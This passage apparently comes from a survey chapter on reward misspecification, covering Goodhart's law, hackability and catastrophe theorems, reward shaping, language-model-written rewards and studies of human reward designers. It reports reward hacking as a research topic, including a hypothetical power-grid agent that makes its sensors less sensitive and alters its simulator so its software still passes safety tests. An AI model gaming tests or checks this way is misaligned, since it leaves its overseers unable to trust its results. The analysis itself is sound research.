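The designer who wrote a spill penalty of 30 instead of 60 still got the slow route in her original building. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to true penalties of 10, 30 and 60, treats the designer as having in effect chosen between the two routes, and uses $\beta = 1$. Her choice of the slow route then changes the probabilities to about 3%, 41% and 56%. The robot has learned that spills are probably serious, but not that the penalty is 30.

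In the building with smoother floors, where the written 30 led the robot to choose the wrong route, the fast route is worth 5, 3 or 0 under those three penalties, and the slow route is always worth 1. A robot that averaged over its uncertainty would still go fast, because the fast route's average is about 1.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose planning cautiously by judging each route on its worst plausible return. The fast route then scores 0 and the slow route 1, so the robot correctly goes slowly.

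The robot can hedge only against penalties that someone has put on its list. If 10 and 30 were the only candidates, the fast route's worst return would be 3, so the cautious robot would take that route.

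## Theory: what follows from maximising an approximate reward

Most learning algorithms maximise the proxy reward as if it were exact. How much harm this does depends on how the proxy differs from the true objective, how many policies the agent can choose from, and how thoroughly it searches them.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart and comes from his 1975 writing on British monetary policy. Its usual wording is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant listed four mechanisms behind the law, three of which need only an imperfect measure and something that maximises it. The fourth involves an adversary who exploits the measure on purpose.

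The simplest consequence is that maximising a score also selects for errors in it. Suppose an outcome's score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is its true value and $X$ is an unrelated error. Choosing the outcome with the highest score favours both high true value and errors that inflate the score. If $V$ and $X$ follow bell curves of the same width, an outcome that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better than average. If the errors are spread twice as widely, it is only 0.8 points better. Selecting harder still raises the true value on average in this case, but by less than it raises the score.

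An approximate reward can also fail when the agent leaves familiar conditions. An office might reward its robot for quick deliveries because, at the speeds people have seen so far, quicker deliveries mean hotter coffee. At three times those speeds, the robot spills the coffee. Faster delivery did improve the coffee, but only within a certain range of speeds, and maximising speed takes the robot out of that range.

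The third mechanism is a broken causal link. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. Selectivity normally indicates quality because good universities attract many applicants, but rejecting strong applicants raises selectivity without making the university better.

Rewarding a stage on the way to a goal can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1,000 each time it reaches a goal, which takes 100 steps, so it averages 10 per step. If its designer adds a reward of 50 for every step spent at a useful halfway stage, the agent does best by staying there forever, even though the added reward is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a simple environment, where even slightly confusing means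 with ends leads to severe misalignment.

### When a proxy is hackable

Two reward functions are hackable if a change of policy can raise the return under one and lower it under the other. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house. Its owner wants the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen cleaned, and each room is worth 1 to her. She considers two shorter instructions, one that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and one that rewards cleaning only the attic.

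| Rooms cleaned | True return | Reward for attic and bedroom | Reward for attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| all three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A reward that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the two rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe because it never ranks a single room above a pair. It scores some outcomes equally when the owner prefers one of them, but it never reverses her preference.

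Rewarding every room equally can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the rooms' true values. If they are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each never reverses the true order. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same reward would make the robot choose the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over the kitchen alone. The owner can safely leave out details that together matter less than anything she includes, but she needs to know the true values to check this.

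Even the safe instruction is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. This policy has an expected true return of 1.5 but an expected reward of 0.5. Cleaning just the attic has a true return of 1 and a reward of 1, so the robot prefers the worse policy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every finite environment. If the agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem also holds for smaller sets of policies that contain an "open" region, meaning that the agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in any direction and remain within the set.

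A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the weights can serve as the policy's coordinates, and return under each reward function increases in one fixed direction. When two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises return under one and lowers it under the other, and an open region of policies has room for that step. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because they also contain an open region. The same is true of policies that are nearly, but not fully, deterministic.

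The result changes for a finite set of policies, such as all those that never act at random. As long as at least two of them behave differently, there is always a proxy that differs from the true reward, isn't constant and can't be hacked. The theorem doesn't help a designer find such a proxy unless she already knows the true reward.

Hackability is also a very strict test. It counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true objective, though an agent is unlikely to find them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. More importantly, the test doesn't measure how much true return the agent loses.

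### Leaving out something the agent can use up

Losses can be much larger when the proxy omits something that needs the same resources as what it rewards. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who always wants more of several attributes, all of which draw on a limited resource such as money or attention. The proxy includes only some of these attributes. If the agent settles on the best state for its proxy, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could reduce one further and use the freed resource to increase an attribute that earns reward.

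Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four scores, and because attention is limited, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The proxy covers revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose these two scores start at 1, the other two start at 7, and no score can fall below 0.

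| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. True utility rises at first, because the system gains a lot of revenue and engagement for a small loss of diversity and well-being. It then falls below its starting level.

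The loss in this example is limited because no score can go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under certain conditions, maximising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any level one cares to name. The conditions are:

- The person values every attribute, and increasing any of them uses up the shared resource.
- Changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
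- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.
- The agent keeps going until it has pushed the proxy as high as it can go.

The second condition holds, for example, when each further unit of an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it requires. The result holds whichever algorithm the agent uses and whichever attributes the designer leaves out, but it depends on the competition for resources. If the omitted attribute naturally improved along with the proxy, the agent would have no reason to sacrifice it.

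### Rare but enormous errors

A proxy that omits nothing can still contain errors, and rare errors can matter more than typical ones. This is a concern for language models, which developers often train with a reward model. To keep the agent where the reward model is reliable, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

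Here $U$ is the proxy reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over outputs sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

Whether the penalty works depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose that, under the original policy, the chance of an error above $t$ points is $1/t^3$, so the chance of an error above 1,000 points is one in a billion. A new policy that makes such errors 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If it instead makes errors above a million points, it can gain the same 10 points by doing so once in 100,000 outputs, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003.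 The agent can therefore get a large reward for almost no penalty, without doing anything useful.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the same thing can happen whenever the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly with size than any exponential curve, and true value is not heavy-tailed. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy, but are no better than it. This does not happen when the errors follow a bell curve, which is light-tailed. If their standard deviation is 1 point, making errors above 1,000 points occur 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 5,000.

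They also prove that if the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes true value rise without limit. The independence assumption matters a great deal. If a reward model scores very good and very bad outputs accurately but mediocre outputs noisily, the highest scores could go almost entirely to mediocre outputs, even if its errors average zero at every level of quality.

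Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, but the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, and using the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of more than 13. Other experiments have still measured over-optimisation with reward models, which Kwa and colleagues think happens because errors and true value are not independent. Their theorem about heavy tails shows only that bad policies exist. They think training is more likely to find a policy with a large KL divergence, which might also have a high true value.

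### From losses to catastrophe

A robot that knocks over a vase may do more harm than good, but nobody would call the result a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, measure an agent's performance against two reference points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what the designer can expect if she doesn't deploy the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a world whose history has nothing to do with her preferences. (Formally, it is a random history that is independent of those preferences and follows the probability distribution with the shortest description.) Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, if

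$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

One example uses Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. Suppose people have spent years building a city. The baseline is the value of a city that they continue to improve, while the orthogonal value might be the value of a world of randomly chosen blocks or empty air. An agent that reduces the city to that state has undone all the benefits of their work, so its performance is catastrophic to degree 1. In a smaller example on a grid, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

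Values lower than the orthogonal value are possible. For example, a designer with a phobia of spiders would prefer random blocks to a city of giant spiders, though only a malicious agent would probably build such a city. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) derives conditions under which an agent with a catastrophic value function can get through an imperfect alignment process. According to Marklund and colleagues, however, it equates full catastrophe with the worst possible performance.

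Knowing that two reward functions are hackable isn't enough to place an agent on this scale. Suppose the designer of the coffee robot sets the penalty for a spill at 59 instead of 60. If the robot can choose from enough routes, the two reward functions are hackable. But if a trip can involve at most one spill, a robot that maximises the wrong reward loses at most 1 point of true return.

A theorem needs further assumptions to show that catastrophe follows from misspecification. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns how its environment works, and that the reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. It also assumes that the agent then learns everything about the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

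The theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true reward that the proxy must contain if the agent is to perform safely:

$$\text{bits of information} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(v \,\|\, \varepsilon)$$

Here $v$ is the lowest true reward that counts as safe, on a scale where the maximum is 1. The number $\varepsilon$ is roughly the true reward the agent would achieve by maximising an unrelated objective. The divergence compares two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $v$ and $\varepsilon$. The quantity $p$ measures how likely a capable agent is to be able to bring about the most attainable single outcome, on average across possible environments. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so she needs a list of about $1/p$ safe ones.

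One example is an AI agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent makes the sensors that trigger them less sensitive, and it changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to do this much damage, because it takes skill to get a harmful change accepted. The designer can fix any loophole she knows about, but there may be too many to find them all in advance.

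Marklund and colleagues estimate that specifying one outcome in such a case might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. With $v = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is a manageable amount of data. An outcome would require terabytes only if $\varepsilon$ were extremely small.

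The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes to share the same reward. The bound then depends on the probability that the agent can reach some outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this is still very unlikely, but they assume that outcomes in the same group are all equally attainable. A broad group such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" would probably be attainable in most environments, and much less information would be required. The theorem therefore gives strong reason to expect catastrophe only if human preferences have little structure that an agent can learn.

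Their definition of catastrophe has also changed. An early version of this work set the lower reference point at the result of maximising an unrelated reward. This relies on assumptions about what an agent maximising that reward would achieve, so they later replaced it with the orthogonal value.

### Remedies and what they cost

Most of the remedies limit how far the agent can pursue the proxy. One keeps the agent close to a policy that people already trust. *Correlated Proxies*, which judges reward hacking against a base policy, assumes that the proxy and the true reward have correlation $r$ in the situations that the base policy visits, and lets them differ in any way elsewhere. The method subtracts a penalty from the proxy return, and the penalty grows as the agent visits situations more or less often than the base policy does.

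Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every true reward that is consistent with the correlation, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This guarantees that

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; rG - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

where $G$ is the gain in proxy return over the base policy. Both gains are in units of the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the base policy. To calculate $\chi^2$, take the ratio of how often the two policies visit each situation, subtract 1, square the result and average it over the base policy's visits.

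Suppose that $r = 0.6$ and that the agent raises its proxy return by 1 unit. If $\chi^2 = 1.25$, its true return must rise by at least 0.2. If $\chi^2 = 2$, the bound is −0.2, so the agent may do worse than the base policy. There is no guarantee if the agent enters a situation that the base policy never visits.

This penalty punishes rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. The policy that raised the rate of one-in-a-billion errors to 1% had a KL divergence of only 0.15, but its $\chi^2$ is about 100,000. The disadvantage is that $\chi^2$ would be just as large if those rare outputs were excellent.

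On five simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues' policies did better than the earlier method's under worst-case rewards. The designer has to guess $r$, however, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. They tried several values for each task and selected 0.3 for traffic control and 0.9 for blood glucose management. Preparing for every possible true reward can also make an agent too cautious. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, but the advantage shrinks when the list of features is wrong.

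Another option is to cap the reward, which removes heavy tails but can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward has a cap and a floor. Such an agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

Designers can also stop training early. In the recommendation example, the best time to stop is when all four scores reach 5, but the proxy keeps rising past that point, so designers can't tell from it when to stop. In their model of catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues prove that however little information the designer provides, some proxy, optimised to some level, will usually beat the best policy available without any information. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The law doesn't specify the right level, and limiting optimisation also limits the good the agent can do.

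Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies that let the agent keep running. The designer could require it to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a true gain. But the agent must then avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down. Or she could keep updating the proxy so that it always rewards the attributes for which a little more of the shared resource would do the most good. This guarantees improvement for a while if the agent doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the updates and doesn't interfere with them. If the agent might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

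In this model, combining the two remedies eventually leads to the best possible state. But at every update, the designer has to know which attributes she currently values most and least relative to the resources they use, including attributes that were originally too hard to measure.

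## How hard maximising is by comparison

A flawed proxy does the most damage when the agent is good at maximising it, and many agents are not. Sometimes the designer knows exactly what counts as success, but the algorithm can't find a way to achieve it. These cases, where maximising is the harder part, are the main evidence against the claim that reward design is harder.

### When success is rare

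Suppose the coffee robot must make 20 turns to reach the desk, with four options at each turn, and only one sequence of turns gets there. Its designer gives it a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else. This sparse reward, which comes only on success, matches the true objective as long as it doesn't matter how the robot gets there. But a robot that chooses at random will arrive about once in 4²⁰ (1.1 trillion) tries. At a thousand simulated tries per second, the robot would take about 35 years on average to get its first reward.

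The robot would learn nothing in the meantime. A common family of algorithms, the policy gradient methods, adjusts the policy after each try by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, $G$ is the return from the attempt, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The last term is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes the actions just taken more likely. When $G$ is 0, the adjustment is 0, so a trillion failures leave the policy unchanged, even if some got 19 turns right.

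*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a trade-off between how well a reward is aligned and how easy it is to learn from. A robot's reward for completing its task may be well aligned but too sparse to learn from, while a reward that is easier to learn from may be misaligned. Learning is harder outside simulation, because a real robot gets far fewer tries and may break something on each one.

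A search space can also be vast without reward being rare. Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, but every game a program plays against itself has a winner, so even beginner-level play produces a reward each time. The hard part is working out which of a few hundred moves contributed to the win.

### Rewarding progress

Designers usually address sparse reward with shaping. If they also reward each correct turn, the robot can find its route one turn at a time, in at most 80 tries. This is risky because the agent maximises the extra reward along with the original one.

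Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

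Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example of the problem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on shaping. Each step earns a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward, a step forward followed by a step back earns 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth forever earns more than one that reaches the goal.

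Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found that the designer can avoid this by basing the extra reward on potentials, the same device that makes it impossible to recover a unique reward from behaviour. If $\Phi(s)$ is the potential of state $s$, such as a score for how close it is to the goal, the extra reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

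To see why this doesn't alter the task, add up the discounted extra rewards over $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \left[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\right] + \dots$$

Each positive term cancels against the negative term in the next bracket, so the sum telescopes, leaving only its two ends:

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

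If the task ends, the designer can set the potential of every final state to 0, which removes the first term. If the task goes on forever, the first term shrinks to 0 as long as the discount factor is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

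In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route still add 3 for a step forward, but they also subtract 3 for a step back. A round trip now loses 2 points, as it did before shaping. Likewise, the bicycle agent would have lost any reward it gained by approaching the goal when it rode away again. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

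Choosing a good potential takes knowledge of the task. In a grid where 80% of moves go in the intended direction, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that as the potential. The ideal potential is the highest return the agent could get from each state. With it, the agent would need to look only one step ahead. But a designer who could calculate these returns would already have solved the maximising problem. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the agent's current estimates of these returns as the potential, and updates them as the agent learns.

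Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as giving the agent better initial estimates of its returns. This kind of shaping is advice about how to maximise, and the designer could supply it without changing the reward. According to Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, the field's standard textbook recommends putting such knowledge into the initial policy or initial estimates.

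*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping, which lacks the guarantee. Direct shaping can fail even when it gives the agent no reason to go in circles. In one of Knox's examples, the agent loses a point for every step that doesn't approach the goal. This reward depends on the designer's beliefs about which steps lead to the goal. If those beliefs are wrong, or someone moves the goal, the agent will learn to go the wrong way.

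Exploration bonuses carry a similar risk. Designers often reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, hoping that it will come across the sparse reward. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that an agent may pursue the bonus at the expense of the task.

### Rewards for limited learners

Shaping that changes the best policy can be useful, because a limited agent may serve its designer best with a reward that differs from what the designer wants. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) showed this by distinguishing the reward that trains an agent from the fitness function that scores its behaviour. It defined the optimal reward as the one that leads a particular agent to the highest expected fitness.

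Their main experiment put an agent in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating satisfied the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Water added nothing, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 10% per step. The agent had 75,000 steps to learn and act. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This was the best:

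| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The true objective does not include thirst, yet every reward function that beat the best purely hunger-based one penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. The agent would eventually have learned the value of water from food alone, because its algorithm converges on the best policy given enough time. The penalty helped by giving it an immediate reason to drink. The size of the penalty also mattered, with fitness peaking at 0.04. Some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent rarely ate.

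Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how this depends on the agent's limits. They simulated a bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions that the bird hadn't taken recently in its current position, and searched for the best weight on that bonus. The bonus helped a lot at intermediate planning depths, where in some cases the bird did as well as one that planned two steps further with only the designer's reward. It made no difference to a bird that didn't plan at all, or to one that planned the eight steps needed to see any worm.

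In a second experiment, the bird could plan far ahead, but it could see a worm only when standing on it and kept no record of where it had just looked.

| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| acts at random | 6.0 |
| learns from the designer's own reward | 0.0086 |
| learns from the best reward found | 74.5 |
| remembers where it has looked | 115.3 |

With the true objective as its reward, the bird ate about 1/700 as many worms as it would have by moving at random. The best reward put a weight of 0.989 on the bonus for neglected actions and 0.147 on eating.

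Reward has two jobs in these experiments, evaluating the agent's behaviour and guiding it, and *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, also separates them. A designer with a perfect maximiser could use one function for both. With a weaker maximiser, she may have to write a second function that deliberately departs from her goal, with values that suit the agent's particular weaknesses. Difficulty in maximising is therefore one cause of bad design. The second function can also go out of date, so designers who improve the algorithm but keep the old reward may introduce a misspecification. For example, a reward that is mostly a bonus for variety suits a forgetful bird, but a bird with a better memory might spend its time collecting the bonus when it could be eating.

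### Letting language models write the reward

If writing a guiding reward is mostly trial and error, a computer can do it. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) popularised this approach with a system built around the language model GPT-4. The model reads a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, then writes 16 reward functions. The system trains a policy on each one, scores the policies and keeps the best reward. It also gives the model a summary of how each part of that reward changed during training, which the model uses to write 16 more. With five rounds in each of five independent runs, the system trains up to 400 policies for a single task.

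*Eureka*'s rewards beat those written by expert researchers on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The comparison slightly favoured the experts, because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit their rewards. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen using *Eureka*'s rewards and a sequence of increasingly hard lessons.

This is weaker evidence that reward design has become easy than it looks, because *Eureka* needs a fitness function to choose between its candidates, and in these experiments the function came with the benchmark. On the 20 tasks with two robot hands, the function only recorded whether the hands had succeeded. People had already decided what success meant, and *Eureka* found a denser reward that made it easier to achieve. By the standard of Singh and colleagues, *Eureka* automated the design of a reward to guide the agent, but people still decided how to evaluate it.

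Later systems mostly improve the search. *RF-Agent* (2026) explores a branching tree of revisions, and *R^2E* (2026) gives copies of the model different roles so that they don't all try similar ideas. The gains from such refinements are uncertain. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices under matched conditions and found that only four clearly helped, all of them simple, such as showing the model a summary of its results. Extra rounds of revision also brought diminishing returns, probably because the models mostly reweighted parts they had already written.

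The same study lists 12 systems that learn from the results of training. In the versions it implements, eight rank their candidates by the benchmark's own score. Two others use AI models to judge the behaviour, in one case by looking at images from the simulation. The remaining two don't rank candidates, though one takes written criticism from a person.

AI judges can work well. The researchers built a system that used a model's ratings of images instead of the benchmark score, and it outranked all but one of the existing methods that used the score. Its success depended on the result being visible. Human ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark at 0.78 for simple manipulation, such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 for physical care and 0.26 for humanoid robots. Some camera views hid the part of the scene that mattered. The AI judge scored those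 videos anyway, and people found the problem only when they looked at them.

More capable models haven't yet removed the need for a fixed test. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), the model GPT-6 Astra writes rewards, compares the results and decides what to change, with no fixed rule for choosing the best one. The researchers still decide how to evaluate the task before the search begins. A model could presumably propose the evaluation too, but someone would then have to check it against what people want.

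### When a computer can check success

In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and the result can serve as a reward of 1 or 0. If the program is sound and someone has stated the theorem correctly, an agent can earn the reward only by proving the theorem, so almost all the difficulty is in finding a proof.

*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) explains that researchers had wondered for decades whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that they can. *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the effort took 10,000 AI agents and 88 hours, which is about a century of work for a single agent if all of them ran throughout. A computer has checked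 the proof, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). Deciding what would count as a solution took no comparable effort in 2026, because the problem already had an official statement and a million-dollar prize.

Here maximising the reward was plainly harder than writing it. Yet three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, disputed that it was the right reward. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), they accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. For example, Landymore (2026) reports in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One...* that mathematicians were still working through the proof and found it nearly incomprehensible.

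In the past, solving a famous problem was a good sign of understanding, because people could rarely do it without developing ideas that others could learn from. A large enough search can find a proof without producing such ideas. The proof still has value, because mathematicians now know the answer. But a reward for understanding would have to measure what people learn from a proof, and a proof assistant checks only whether it is valid. OpenAI's agents completed the maximising in under four days, but the medallists' complaint is about what should be rewarded, which no search could settle.

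### Whether an agent pursues its reward

So far the argument has treated trained agents as if they were trying to get reward. Some researchers reject this with the slogan "reward is not the optimisation target". They point out that in algorithms like policy gradient methods, reward only controls how strongly each experience changes the policy. In the formula above, the return $G$ is a multiplier. The formula doesn't require the agent to represent reward or care about it, and the agent may run without receiving any reward once training stops.

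On this view, an agent picks up whatever habits or aims happened to produce reward in training. If the coffee robot trains in a building where spills happen only on carpet, it may learn to avoid carpets. It would earn as much reward there as a robot that had learned to avoid spills, and the difference would show only in a building with slippery tiles. The view also implies that some forms of reward hacking are less likely. A cleaning robot could earn a high reward by disabling its own vision, but if it never does so in training, no reward will reinforce that behaviour.

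How far the objection holds depends on the algorithm. Sorg and colleagues' bird used its reward function to plan, choosing the actions with the highest predicted reward, so it was designed to pursue reward. For agents trained with policy gradients, the objection is correct about the mechanism. It also applies to the theorems about over-optimisation and catastrophe, which assume that the agent has found the policy with the highest proxy return. An agent trained on a proxy may be nowhere near that policy. Whether a trained agent seeks reward is therefore an empirical question, and tests of current language models provide some evidence.

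The protection weakens as agents get better at maximising reward. An agent that explores poorly misses rare exploits for the same reason it misses rare successes, and better exploration uncovers both. The bicycle agent needed little exploration to find its loop, since riding in a circle is easy to do by accident.

The objection doesn't make the designer's job easier either. If reward were the agent's target, she could at least work out the best policy for a given reward function and check whether she liked it. If reward only shapes the agent, even a perfect reward function may produce an agent with the wrong aims, and the outcome also depends on the algorithm, the starting policy and the experiences the agent has. Singh and colleagues' definition already allows for this, because under it the quality of a reward function depends on the behaviour it produces in a particular learner.

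## Studies of people who write reward functions

If the quality of a reward function depends on what a particular agent learns from it, trial and error is the natural way to find a good one. The designer writes a reward, trains an agent, watches what it does and adjusts the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* records a joke name for the practice, "graduate student descent", in a footnote.

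Booth and colleagues studied how this process affects the rewards. They first tested thousands of reward functions under different learning settings, then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning design their own.

### Four numbers and a grid

Both studies used Hungry Thirsty, a version of the food-and-water grid that Singh and colleagues used in their search for the best reward. The agent still has to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, now out of 200, and still can't eat while it is thirsty.

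The designer chooses four numbers, written [*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*]:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | *a* | *b* |
| Not hungry | *c* | *d* |

One of the options is the true objective itself. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] gives a point for every step without hunger.

For the computer tests, Booth and colleagues picked each number from nine values between −1 and 1, and discarded combinations that would clearly lead the agent to drink and never eat. That left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of every action in every state. They then ranked the reward functions by how long the agents went without hunger during training. Finally, they changed one setting, trained again and compared the two rankings.

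They measured agreement between two rankings of reward functions with Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs both rankings put in the same order. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree on half, as two random rankings would on average.

| Setting changed | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order (ignoring ties) |
|---|---|---|
| discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
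| discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |

How two rewards ranked under one setting barely predicted how they ranked under another. For example, agents given the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 6 steps without hunger per episode when the discount factor was 0.99, and about 47 when it was 0.8.

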